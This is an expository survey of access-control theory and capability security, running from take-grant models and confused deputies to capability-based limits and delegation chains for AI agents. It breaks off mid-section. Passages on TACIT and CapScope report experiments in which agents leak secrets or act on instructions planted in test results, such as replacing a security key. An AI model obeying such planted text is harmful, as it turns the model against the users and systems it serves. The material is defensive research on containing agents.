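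It may still be possible to prove a particular system safe, and Harrison and colleagues warned against reading the theorem as ruling this out. They gave an algorithm for checking systems in which each command makes only one change, but considered such systems unrealistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Safety can also always be decided if nobody can create new subjects or resources, but the calculation probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

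The theorem still allows a program to find any possible leak eventually by trying every sequence of commands. If no leak is possible, the program may run forever without confirming this. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes tools that look for leaks, starting where one seems most likely. When such a tool finds nothing, the administrator has some evidence of safety but no proof.

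In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara criticise the belief that safety is undecidable wherever users can pass on rights at their own discretion. They give an algorithm that decides safety for one well-known scheme of this kind, in which owners grant and transfer rights. Its running time grows with the cube of the input size.

Trusted subjects, such as administrators, can always give rights away, so an analysis that includes changes they start would call almost every system unsafe. Harrison and colleagues proposed deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before the analysis. But a trusted subject that never starts a change can still be an intermediary in someone else's, and deleting it hides that route. Li and Tripunitara correct this mistake by keeping trusted subjects in the matrix and assuming only that they start no changes themselves.

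### The take-grant model

Another approach is to fix the rules in advance and choose ones that are easy to analyse. The *take-grant model* draws a system as a graph. Its points are subjects and resources, and an arrow from one point to another shows which rights the first has over the second. Besides reading and writing, there are two special rights, "take" and "grant". Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives the four rules for changing rights:

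- **Take:** a subject with "take" over something can copy any right which that thing holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with "grant" over something can give it any right which the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights over something.

In Ben's firm, the settings service has the "grant" right over every agent. If it also has write access to B, it can give that access to Ben's agent in one step.

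Other routes are harder to see. Suppose a monitoring program has "take" over Ben's agent, so that it can copy the agent's rights and inspect the same files. The monitor can also write to B. Rights seem to flow only from the agent to the monitor, but if both programs follow the rules in the right order, write access to B can flow the other way:

1. The agent creates a new folder and has "take" and "grant" over it.
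2. The monitor uses its "take" over the agent to copy "grant" over the folder.
3. The monitor grants the folder its right to write to B.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

The direction of a "take" or "grant" arrow therefore doesn't matter between subjects that cooperate, which also makes the model easy to analyse. An algorithm can group all the subjects that such arrows connect, since any right held by one member of a group can reach the others. It then looks for the few kinds of path along which a right can cross from one group to another. Bishop reports that the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of new points. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) argued for this kind of precise analysis because simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways,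 which informal arguments often overlook.

The model has separate tests for sharing and stealing. A right can be *shared* with Ben's agent if some sequence of steps would bring it there with everyone's cooperation. It can be *stolen* if it can reach the agent without any of its original holders granting it to anyone. The test for stealing would miss the faulty settings service, because the service held write access to B and granted it. An administrator worried about confused deputies should therefore use the test for sharing, which assumes the service cooperates, because a program that an attacker can mislead may take any step it is able to take.

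Real systems rarely fit the four rules. AWS's policies contain patterns, conditions and denials that the graph cannot express, and in Kubernetes anyone with the right to start a program also gains the rights of other accounts. But designers can borrow some of the restrictions that make analysis possible. Bishop describes a broader class of systems in which the safety question is also decidable. In these systems, a newly created subject never has more rights than its creator, and types cannot create each other in a cycle, so if people can create agents, agents can't create people, directly or through something else they create. A settings service could adopt both restrictions by letting Ben create agents with at most his own rights and giving no agent the power to create employee accounts.

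## How do capabilities differ from ambient authority?

To read a file, a Unix program calls open() with the file's name, such as "budget.txt". The operating system checks whether the user the program runs for may read that file. The call doesn't include proof of the program's right to the file or specify which of the program's rights to use. It succeeds if any of them covers the request.

*Ambient authority* is authority that a program exercises merely by naming a resource. Miller and colleagues compare it to doors without keys that open by themselves when a suitable person walks up. File permissions on Windows, macOS, Linux and phones work this way, according to Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introduction for programmers. Hardy's compiler relied on ambient authority when it overwrote the billing file.

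If open() succeeds, it returns a *file descriptor*, a small number that stands for an entry in a table the operating system keeps for that program. The program uses this number instead of the file's name for every later read or write. It can also pass the open file to another program, which can then use the file even if it had no right to open it by name. An open file passed this way is close to a capability, because it both identifies the file and carries the right to use it. The receiving program can't forge one, because a made-up number such as 7 works only if the operating system has put an open file in entry 7 of that program's table.

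### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that each copy the contents of foo.txt into bar.txt:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first command, the shell (the program that reads what the user types) gives cp two file names as strings, and cp opens the files itself. Because the user might have typed any two names, the least authority that lets cp do its job includes access to every file the user can open.

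In the second command, the shell opens both files before starting cat and passes them to it. The cat program reads from one and writes to the other, so it doesn't need their names or access to anything else. Unix still runs cat with all the user's authority, so a malicious version could delete her other files. But the system could take that authority away without breaking this command, whereas doing so would break cp.

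The authority a program needs therefore depends partly on how it receives its instructions. Habitat Chronicles applies this to a word processor. When a user picks a document in the "Open" window, today's systems usually give the program the document's name, which the program then uses to open it. The operating system could instead open the document and pass it to the program directly. The user would click on the same things as before, but choosing the document would also grant the program access to it. A word processor with no other access couldn't encrypt the rest of her files and demand a ransom, though it could still ruin the one she picked.

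### The compiler with capabilities

Suppose Tymshare had installed Hardy's compiler on a capability system. Tymshare would give the compiler a reference to STAT, the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a reference to a debug file along with the program to compile. The compiler would keep the two references under different names and use the first for statistics and the second for debugging output.

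A user who wants to destroy BILL now has to pass the compiler a reference to BILL, and doesn't have one. Typing the name produces only a string, and the compiler can't turn a string into an open file.

The compiler holds rights from Tymshare and from the user, but it uses one reference for each write. The system therefore never forms the union of the two sets of rights, which the attacker exploited. It also doesn't need to compute their intersection, which would have left the compiler unable to write anything. Hat switching gave the same results, but only if the programmer remembered to switch before opening each file. With capabilities, the compiler can't write without choosing a reference, and the user's reference comes with the user's request.

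Capabilities also enforce part of the basic rule without a separate check. Ana can give her assistant only references that she holds, so the grant can't exceed her rights when she makes it. Ben can't give his agent write access to file B, because he has no reference to B.

Capabilities let a program keep its sources of authority separate, but its programmer still has to use the right one. If Ben's settings service accepts the name "B" from him, looks up its own reference to B and passes that to his agent, it is a confused deputy again. Miller and colleagues give a similar warning about a program that tries every key it has until one opens the door. A programmer can also send debugging output to the statistics file by mistake.

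### Four models and seven properties

Some disagreements about capabilities arise because people use the word for different designs. Miller and colleagues distinguish four models, starting with access control lists:

- **Access control lists:** the system stores each column of the access matrix with its resource.
- **Capabilities as rows:** the system stores each row with its subject.
- **Capabilities as keys:** each subject holds keys that it can copy for anyone. To use a resource, it picks a key and, separately, a lock.
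- **Object capabilities:** a subject can reach something only through a reference to it. Programs and files are both objects, and a message to an object can include references to others.

The paper compares the models on seven properties. "Unspecified" means that the model itself doesn't settle the matter.

| Property | What it means | Access control lists | Rows | Keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
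| A. No designation without authority | Whatever identifies a resource also carries the right to use it | no | unspecified | no | yes |
| B. Dynamic subject creation | Subjects can create new subjects, so each running program can have rights of its own | no, in practice | yes, in practice | yes | yes |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | Subjects manage the rights they hold, instead of editing a list kept with each resource | no, in practice | yes, in practice | yes | yes |
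| D. No ambient authority | A subject must select the right it is using | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Composability of authorities | A resource can also be a subject, so a program can stand in for a file | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | A subject can pass a right only to a subject it already has access to | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
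| G. Dynamic resource creation | The system can protect resources that people create while it is running | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A program must select which of its rights to use (property D) to avoid becoming a confused deputy, and it is safer still if the program can identify a resource only by presenting a right to it (property A). Property A implies property D, because presenting a right requires selecting it. Least privilege requires properties B and G. Without B, Maya can't start a program with only some of her rights, and without G, nobody can limit a program to a file that didn't exist when the administrator set up the system.

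The table also helps explain why Miller and colleagues don't regard access control lists and capabilities as equivalent. An access control list has to name its subjects, and somebody has to keep those names up to date. Listing a program that runs for two seconds is impractical, so the lists usually name people, and all of a person's programs share that person's rights. A program also needs some other way to refer to a file, such as a path, which separates designation from authority.

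The authors favour object capabilities, and several of their judgements about access control lists describe the systems they knew in 2003. Phones now commonly give each app its own identity, which is finer than one identity per person but still coarser than one per running program. An app that opens two documents for two purposes therefore has the same rights for both.

### How references spread

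Habitat Chronicles lists three ways for a program to get a reference to an object in an object-capability system. The program can create the object itself, start with a reference supplied by its own creator, or receive one in a message from another program.

Suppose Maya's filing assistant holds references to an invoice and to a printing program. It can send the printing program a message that includes the invoice reference, and the program can then read the invoice. The assistant needs both references, because it passes on the first and uses the second to send the message. The printing program can't take the invoice reference from the assistant; the assistant has to send it.

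Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of programs, no program in either group can ever create one. An analyst can therefore follow the references to set an upper limit on what the assistant might reach, without knowing what any of the programs do.

This reasoning fails if programs can get around the references. In C++, code can turn an ordinary number into a reference to whatever is at that memory address. In Java, two pieces of code can communicate through a shared variable even if neither holds a reference to the other. So neither language is an object-capability language as it stands.

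A program can also pass on less authority than it holds. An assistant with a reference to a folder can create an object that can only read one file in that folder, and give another program a reference to the object, without an administrator's help. The payroll program could share the average salary in the same way, by giving Maya a reference to an object whose only operation returns the average. The object can read the salary file even though Maya can't. The firm therefore needs no special mechanism like Unix's set-user-ID mark or Java's doPrivileged call, but it still has to write the code correctly.

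### Can a system keep capabilities from spreading?

The *confinement problem* is how to run a program without letting it leak what it receives. Karger wrote in 1988 that capability systems had "a fundamental inability" to solve it. The best-known argument for this view comes from a 1984 paper by Boebert, about a system with two security levels. A program may read at its own level or below and may write at its own level or above, so information should only ever move upwards. Boebert described an attack by two cooperating programs:

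1. The low-level program holds a capability to write to a low-level area of memory. It stores a copy of that capability in the area itself.
2. The high-level program may read the area. It reads the capability and now holds it too.
3. The high-level program reads a secret and uses the capability to write the secret to the low-level area.

The attack depends on the second step, in which the high-level program gets a capability by reading data. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems treat reading data and fetching a capability as separate operations that require separate rights. Such a system can let the high-level program read low-level data without letting it fetch capabilities from there, which blocks the second step.

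Boebert's argument does hold for systems in which a capability is a string of characters, because anyone who can copy text can copy the capability. The access tokens online services use today are strings.

In *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (1997), Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues raised a related objection. If two programs can exchange references, they can share their capabilities without the system's involvement, so users have to trust every program that receives a capability to protect it. The reply is that programs can exchange references only if they are connected, and whoever starts them can withhold that connection.

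Miller and Shapiro show how to do this with a calculator program from an untrusted maker. The customer takes only the program's code and starts it herself, supplying every reference it begins with. If she supplies none that leads back to the maker, the calculator can't send her figures there. She couldn't be sure of this with a calculation service already running on the maker's computer, because she couldn't know what other connections it had. Their solution doesn't cover hidden signals, such as a program that reveals a secret through the time it takes to answer.

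Preventing two programs from exchanging capabilities achieves little if they can still exchange messages, since the payroll program could send the assistant the salaries. Habitat Chronicles therefore argues that trying to forbid delegation is useless. To confine a program, its user has to control what it can communicate with.

### Can anyone take a capability back?

Once the assistant holds a reference, Ana can't reach into its memory and delete it. Some researchers concluded that capability systems can't withdraw access. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, had already examined the conflict between passing rights on freely and revoking them later, and Miller and Shapiro credit him with the usual solution. Suppose Ana wants her assistant to use the budget until Friday:

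1. Ana, who holds a reference to the budget, creates two linked objects, a *forwarder* and a *revoker*.
2. She gives the assistant a reference to the forwarder and keeps the revoker.
3. The assistant sends its requests to the forwarder, which passes them to the budget and returns the answers. The assistant can use the forwarder exactly as if it were the budget.
4. On Friday, Ana tells the revoker to cut the connection. The assistant still holds its reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer leads anywhere.

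This works only because a program can stand in for a file (property E in the table). It also covers anyone the assistant passed its access to. If the assistant gave the forwarder to a translation program on Wednesday, that program loses access to the budget on Friday, even if Ana doesn't know the program exists.

Programmers can use the same construction for other limits. A forwarder might pass on only read requests, work only during office hours, or stop after one use.

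However, Ana has to set up the forwarder before she gives the assistant access to the budget, because she can't insert one once the assistant has a direct reference. The budget must also never return a direct reference to itself, because the assistant could keep it and bypass the forwarder. Every request also takes an extra step, although KeyKOS and EROS, two capability operating systems, reduced the extra work by storing where each forwarder led.

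Forwarders also matter when Ana herself loses access. If the firm gave her the budget through a forwarder and she passed that forwarder on to her assistant, the firm can cut them both off together, as it could by checking her rights at each use. But if an administrator only deletes the reference from Ana's own list, the assistant keeps its copy. Under the basic rule, checked at each use, the assistant would lose access too.

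### Objections that remain

Capabilities work for whoever holds them, which makes theft a problem. On a single computer, the operating system can store capabilities where programs can't access them directly. Between computers, a capability usually has to be sent as a string, which a program can leak in a log or an email. Anyone who obtains the string can use it as the rightful holder could. Narrow permissions and early expiry limit the damage but don't prevent it.

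It is also hard to say who has access to something. In 1984 Karger and Herbert argued that a security officer investigating an incident needs a list of everyone who can access the resource involved, and they proposed a system that could produce one. But Miller and Shapiro point out that the list would leave out Ana's assistant, because Ana followed good practice and gave the assistant a reference to the forwarder rather than to the budget.

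Habitat Chronicles concedes that nobody can know who holds a capability, but argues that access control lists create only an illusion of knowing, because people share passwords. An executive's assistant often knows the executive's password, so the system records both people's actions under one name. Ana could instead give each recipient a separate forwarder that records who received it and why. If someone misuses the budget, the record identifies the person who answers for that access, who may not be the person who used it. For most investigations this is better than a shared password, but people have to set up forwarders that keep records, whereas an access control list exists by default.

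Rights that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this for a system with rules of the form "whoever has both of these can get that". Spera uses "capability" to mean something a system can do, rather than a reference, but the argument also applies to rights. Suppose one agent can read the salaries and another can send mail outside the firm. Neither can leak the salaries alone, but they can together, and a firm that approves each agent separately would miss this.

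The proof needs only one rule and three abilities, the two that are combined and the forbidden one they produce. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have long known of the effect. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that depended on more than one earlier result. Such combinations are therefore common, although most are presumably harmless. If designers know all the rules, a program can quickly work out everything a given combination allows. Writing down every rule is harder, because somebody has to notice that an agent able to read salaries and send mail can leak the salaries.

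*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a table that shows, for every pair of tools, whether an agent may use the second after the first. For example, it could forbid sending mail after reading salaries. But a table of pairs can't forbid a dangerous combination of three tools without also forbidding two of them together. This is a reason not to expect too much of capabilities, but access control lists have the same weakness, so it doesn't make them a better choice.

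The largest practical obstacle to using capabilities is existing software, because most programs are written to open files by name and break if the system stops them. Hardy, whose compiler story did much to promote capabilities, has joked that the last thing anyone writes for a secure capability system is always a layer for running Unix. Programs inside that layer have ambient authority again, although the system can still isolate the layer from everything else.

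Programming languages have the same difficulty. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close) defines a subset of Java that supports capabilities. Programmers can keep their usual tools, but not all of Java's standard libraries, because some open any file whose name they receive. Capabilities can also make programs awkward, because when a procedure deep inside a program needs a file, every procedure in the chain of calls leading to it normally has to accept the reference and pass it along.

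### Capsicum and seL4

Capsicum adds capabilities to Unix without replacing it. Researchers at Cambridge and Google presented it in 2010, and it is now part of the operating system FreeBSD. A program first opens the files it needs in the usual way, then makes a call that puts it into *capability mode*, which it can't leave. From then on, the operating system blocks it from opening files by their full names. The program can still use the files it already has open, any that other programs pass to it, and files inside a folder it has open. It can also narrow its rights to an open file, for example to reading only.

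This removes the excess authority that cat has on ordinary Unix. FreeBSD's version of tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, uses capability mode for the same purpose. Tcpdump interprets data from strangers, and a bug in the code that does this could let an attacker take control of the program. In capability mode, the attacker could use only what tcpdump already had open. But developers have to adapt each program, and one that needs new files while it runs may require substantial changes.

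The second system, seL4, is a complete kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls the hardware. A program can ask the kernel for something only by using a capability it holds. The kernel records which capabilities came from which, so a program can withdraw every copy that descends from one of its own, without a forwarder. Its developers have a formal proof that the kernel's code meets its specification. In 2017 Habitat Chronicles reported that seL4 was beginning to appear in military aircraft and that it can also run Linux as a guest. A company can keep its Linux programs and rely on seL4 to separate one guest from another.

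### AI agents with capabilities

Tools for AI agents often rely on ambient authority. A coding agent, for example, can typically read or change any file in its working area just by naming it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends replacing such broad access with capabilities for single tasks. Each capability would specify the resource, the permitted operation, an expiry date and whether the holder may pass it on.

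*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that comes close to the object-capability model. The AI agent writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools directly. To use files, a program requests a reference to one folder for the length of a marked block of code. It can name files inside that folder, but a name has no effect without the reference. Before anything runs, the compiler rejects any program that could keep the reference after the block ends, so access expires without anyone having to revoke it.

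TACIT also guards against an agent reading a secret and then sending it somewhere. It wraps secret text in a container and lets the agent's code process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities and so can't write to a file or contact a server. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without the container, secrets leaked in 2 trials with one model and 11 with the other.

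The agents did about as well as they did with ordinary tools. On simulated customer service tasks they scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher, and one model solved 41.7% of a set of real programming problems, compared with 43.3% with ordinary tools. The guarantee doesn't cover other programs the agent starts, such as a command on the user's computer, because the compiler can't check what they do.

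In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) present CapScope, which controls a team of coding agents. In their example, one agent runs the tests and another repairs the code. Before any agent reads the project, a language model uses the user's request and a list of file names to propose which rights the task will require. The harness sets these as the upper limit and gives each agent only some of them, so the agent that runs the tests can't change the code. If the test results contain a planted instruction to replace a security key, that agent may try to obey, but the harness blocks the change.

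The researchers planted instructions in 75 runs under each of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Runs in which the planted action took place | Successful repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

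The shared permissions had to cover everything any agent needed, so the agent that read the planted text could also change the code. Dividing the same task's permissions between agents stopped most of the remaining attacks. The task also took more than twice as long as it did under ambient authority, partly because agents kept retrying actions the harness had blocked. The test used one model and five small repairs, so the slowdown could be quite different in larger projects.

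### What capability tokens leave out

Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope is not an object-capability system. The model still names files with strings, and the harness allows a request if any permission in the agent's store covers it, so the agent doesn't choose which permission to use. If one agent held permissions for its own records as well as for the user's files, it could confuse them just as Hardy's compiler did. CapScope avoids most such cases by giving each agent few permissions. It also keeps the permissions outside the text that the model reads, so an agent can't leak them in a message.

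Other mechanisms that people call capabilities, or compare with them, lack different properties:

| Mechanism | What it lacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| POSIX capabilities, which divide the Unix administrator's power into a fixed set of rights | They don't refer to particular resources, programs don't select them, and nobody can create new ones | A program with the right to change file ownership can change the owner of any file |
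| Unix file descriptors | An access control list governs the channel for passing them on, and a program can imitate a file only in part | Confinement depends on that list, and forwarders work for some uses only |
| Tokens that travel as text | Holders can pass them to anyone they can send text to | Boebert's attack works, and a thief can use a copy |
| CapScope's permissions | Names are separate from rights, and agents don't select a right | An agent with rights from two sources could mix them up |

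Several proposals for AI agents add identity and time limits to tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes tokens that contain the agent's identity, its authority and an expiry date. If services verify the identity, a stolen token is little use to anyone else, and the services' records can show which agent acted. But an agent can then no longer delegate just by handing over its token. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the PORTICO system withdraws an agent's tokens as soon as it finishes the part of the task that needed them.

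These additions make tokens safer to use but don't by themselves connect each right to its purpose. The MCP framework defines a capability as a signed record of a tool, the permitted inputs, the type of operation and a time limit. Before each call, the system checks that the agent holds a valid record for the tool. It doesn't check who supplied the record or for which job, so an agent with records from two customers could still use one customer's record on the other's job.

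*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces its design to object capabilities, but it prevents confused deputies by limiting an agent to the rights that everyone in the delegation chain holds. This stops an agent from using its own rights to do what its caller isn't allowed to do. It would also have stopped Hardy's compiler from recording statistics, because the compiler's users had no right to write to the statistics file.

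## What limits remain when agents delegate to other agents?

An AI agent can hand parts of its task to other agents. Suppose Maya asks a planning agent to check the firm's invoices. The planner divides the work into steps and gives some of them to an executor, which calls a tool that opens the files. Each hand-over is a new grant, so the limit on the whole *delegation chain* is the intersection of Maya's rights with every grant along it:

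E = P ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

Maya grants permissions to the planner, the planner grants permissions to the executor, and so on down the chain. Each further grant can remove permissions from what the last agent receives, but can never add any. A permission lasts only until the earliest expiry time on the chain.

| Link | What it receives | Until | What it can use | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | invoice: read, write; contract: read, write | 17:00 | the same | 17:00 |
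| Planner | invoice: read, write; contract: read | 13:00 | the same | 13:00 |
| Executor | invoice: read; contract: read; salaries: read | 11:00 | invoice: read; contract: read | 11:00 |
| Tool | invoice: read, write | 12:00 | invoice: read | 11:00 |

The planner included the salaries in its grant to the executor, but neither Maya nor the planner can read them, so the executor can't either. The executor then tried to give the tool write access until noon, but the executor itself had only read access until 11:00, so the tool gets only that. An attacker who took over the executor could use this chain only to read two files until 11:00.

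Once a link drops a permission, no later link can recover it. This is a drawback because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, agents often discover what they need only after seeing some results. If the executor finds an error in the invoice, it has to ask the planner for a new grant that includes write access. If the planner had no write access, the request would have to go back to Maya.

### SPKI certificates

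Somebody has to calculate the intersection, and the service holding the files may never have heard of the planner or the executor. SPKI, a system of signed grants from the 1990s, solves this by letting the service calculate the result from the grants themselves. Ellison (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, reduces each grant to five fields: the issuer (I), the subject who receives the authority (S), whether the subject may pass it on (D), the authority itself (A) and the dates between which it is valid (V). Cryptographic keys identify the issuer and the subject, and the issuer signs the grant so that nobody can alter it. Two grants then combine into one:

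⟨I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁⟩ + ⟨I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂⟩ → ⟨I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂⟩

The rule applies only if the subject of one grant is the issuer of the next (S₁ = I₂), the first grant permits delegation, and both intersections succeed. For example, take these two grants:

- Maya to the planner, may delegate, {(invoice, read), (invoice, write), (contract, read)}, 9:00 to 13:00
- Planner to the executor, may not delegate, {(invoice, read), (contract, read), (salaries, read)}, 9:30 to 11:00

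The two grants reduce to a single grant from Maya to the executor, which covers {(invoice, read), (contract, read)} from 9:30 to 11:00 and includes no right to delegate. It starts at the later of the two start times and ends at the earlier of the two end times. Repeating this step reduces a longer chain. The service can also write its own access control list entry for Maya in this form, with itself as the issuer, so P enters the calculation as another grant.

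SPKI doesn't need to list every permission. In one of Ellison's examples, one grant covers a whole file server and another covers only its /pub/cme directory. Each grant is a list of terms, and the second has all the terms of the first plus one for the directory. The intersection of the two is the longer list. This works only if an extra term always restricts a grant, so whoever designs the terms has to follow that convention.

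The delegation field, unlike a plain intersection, lets Maya give the planner the right to read the contract without letting it pass that right on. The planner then can't sign a valid grant for the executor, but it can still send the executor a copy of the contract.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called *caveats*, without contacting the service or having a signing key. The method uses HMAC, which combines a key with some text to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

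1. The file service has a secret key, k. It writes an identifier for Maya's files and calculates s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier). The planner receives the identifier and s₀.
2. The planner adds the caveat "read only" and calculates s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only"). It gives the executor the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The executor adds "before 11:00" and calculates s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 11:00"). It gives the tool the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₁.
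4. The tool sends all of this to the service with its request. The service starts from k, repeats the calculations and checks that it also arrives at s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

To remove "before 11:00", the tool would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. To remove "read only" and keep the time limit, it would need HMAC(s₀, "before 11:00"), which it can't calculate without s₀. Adding a caveat that says "reading and writing allowed" wouldn't help, because the request would still have to satisfy "read only".

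The executor still has s₁, so it can use the files without the time limit it placed on the tool. It could also send s₁ to the tool later. The caveats therefore limit the tool to what the executor chose to give it, but don't protect against the two working together.

A service must also understand each caveat and refuse any request with one it doesn't recognise, which makes limits such as "only for checking the March invoices" hard to express. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects scopes by comparing their meaning with the task and puts the selected scopes in a macaroon. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening the selection, but it can't correct a selection that was too broad to begin with.

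### OAuth token exchange

In OAuth token exchange, a program gives the issuing server one token and gets back another, so the server decides whether the new token carries less authority. The standard by Jones and colleagues can represent a chain by nesting one "act" field inside another. If Maya's request passes through the planner to the executor, the executor's token can name Maya as the subject, the executor as the current actor and the planner as an earlier actor. However, a service must base its decision on a request only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The planner's entry is purely informational, so the service can't use distrust of the planner as a reason to refuse the request.

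The standard also doesn't require the new token to have fewer scopes than the old one, or even the same scopes. A program may request particular scopes. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scopes and lifetimes to reduce abuse, but leave the policy to each server. In one of the standard's examples, the new token has the same three scopes as the old one (orders, profile and history) and expires about 50 minutes later. A chain of such exchanges could outlast Maya's original token by hours.

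A general rule would be hard to write, because scopes mean different things at different services. A server can easily check whether "orders" is in the list "orders, profile, history", but it needs further instructions to tell whether "read customer table" at a database allows more than "orders" at a shop.

A 2026 draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, defines six ways to preserve the list of actors over several exchanges. Some of these methods let others verify the list. Another IETF draft adds a signed receipt for each actor, so that a service can check who added the earlier entries without relying only on the latest server. Either would help an investigator establish who took part. But a reliable list of actors doesn't itself limit what they may do, so the issuing server would still need a rule about scopes.

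| | SPKI certificates | Macaroons | OAuth token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add a link | Any holder whose grant permits it | Any holder | A program the issuing server accepts |
| What narrows the authority | The service intersects the grants | The service enforces every caveat | The issuing server's policy, if it has one |
| Evidence of earlier links | Each issuer's key | None, unless a caveat names them | Names, for information only |
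| Who can check the result | Anyone with the issuers' public keys | Whoever has the secret key | Any service that trusts the issuing server |

### Composite principals

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes enforcing the intersection in a central policy engine that checks each action an AI agent takes. The paper treats the whole delegation chain as the requester, which it calls a *composite principal*. For each link, the chain records the delegating party's identity, the permissions it held when it delegated, the time and how long the delegation lasts. Each party signs the grant it makes, so nobody can remove a link or change its permissions without invalidating a signature.

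A permission in this model has a resource, an operation, a set of conditions and an expiry time. A grant must be a subset of the giver's permissions and can't expire later than they do. SPKI would trim the planner's grant to the executor, but this system would reject it as malformed because it includes the salaries. If every grant passes the subset test, the last set of permissions is contained in all the earlier ones, so taking the intersection serves as a second check.

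If a permission includes its expiry time, then "read the invoice until 13:00" and "read the invoice until 11:00" are different members of a set, and a literal intersection would discard both. An implementation has to compare the resource and operation and then keep the earlier time, much as SPKI does.

When an agent proposes an action, the engine does the following:

1. It removes expired permissions from every link's set.
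2. It intersects the sets that remain.
3. If the action needs a permission outside the intersection, the engine refuses it.
4. It checks the action's details against the permission's conditions, such as a maximum payment.
5. It checks what has happened earlier in the session. For example, it may block email to outsiders after the agent has read a confidential file.
6. It decides whether to let the action proceed, change it, pause it, reduce the agent's permissions or ask a person, and passes instructions to the systems that enforce the decision.
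7. It records the chain, the decision and the rules it applied.

The paper reports tests of a small implementation with simulated agents. In 5,000 randomly generated chains of up to six links, the implementation always calculated the correct intersection, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the giver lacked. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average for chains of up to 16 links, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

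The paper also tested whether an investigator could detect tampering with the records. Each of 2,000 trials deleted one record from a log in which each record contained a code calculated from the one before. Checking these codes exposed 88.2% of the deletions but missed those of the final record, because no later record contained a code calculated from it. Adding a regular signed statement of which record was the latest exposed all the deletions.

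These results show that the code follows the model and is fast enough to use. They don't show how well it would control real agents, and the paper doesn't claim they do. The main limitation it states is that the software running an agent has to let the engine intervene. Nearly all such software allows this just before a tool call, but little of it does so when the agent forms a plan. The paper also leaves open how to design a suitable policy language, how to keep one reliable record across several organisations and how to formally verify a large deployment. The engine only limits what an agent may do, so it won't stop an agent from making poor decisions within its permissions.

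### Authority from outside the chain

The paper also claims that attenuation rules out the confused deputy, because a deputy's rights can never exceed its caller's. This is true of rights passed down the chain, but a program may also hold rights from outside it. Suppose the tool in Maya's chain has a service account for nightly maintenance that can write to every invoice. The executor asks the tool to mark an invoice as paid. The chain permits only reading, but if the tool sends the file server its service account's credential, the server will accept it and make the change.

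The engine can prevent this by checking the write against Maya's chain before the tool contacts the server, provided the tool has no other route to the server. The engine must also allow the nightly maintenance, which Maya's chain doesn't cover. The natural solution is a separate chain for maintenance that starts with the tool's own rights. Something then has to decide which chain each action belongs to, and the algorithm above doesn't do this because it takes the chain as an input.

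The same problem can occur without a service account. Suppose the tool also works for Ben, who may write to invoices. If it handles Maya's request but attaches Ben's chain to the write, the engine will intersect the sets correctly and approve the change. Every signature is genuine, and every grant in Ben's chain is narrower than the one before. The tool is still a confused deputy because it has used Ben's authority for Maya's request. Attenuation prevents a request from gaining rights along its own chain, but a program that holds several chains can still attach the wrong one.

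Gallo proves that this is a general problem. No system can have all three of these properties:

- It decides whether to allow an action from the rights a program holds, without considering which request caused the action.
- It lets a program hold rights of its own alongside those that came with a request.
- It guarantees that no request can cause a program to use rights that didn't come with that request.

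The proof builds on Gallo's result about requests that differ only in what caused them. If a system ignores the cause, it must treat the tool's write for Maya and its nightly maintenance the same way, allowing both or refusing both. Gallo considers it impractical to take away programs' own rights and unsafe to accept confused deputies, so Gallo recommends making the decision depend on the cause.

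### Proof of continuity

Gallo's alternative, *Proof-of-Continuity*, starts a chain when somebody makes a request and selects the rights that go with it. Write C₀ for those rights and Cᵢ for the rights at step i. Each later step must meet two conditions:

- It is a genuine continuation of the step before it.
- Its rights are no greater than those of the step before it (Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ).

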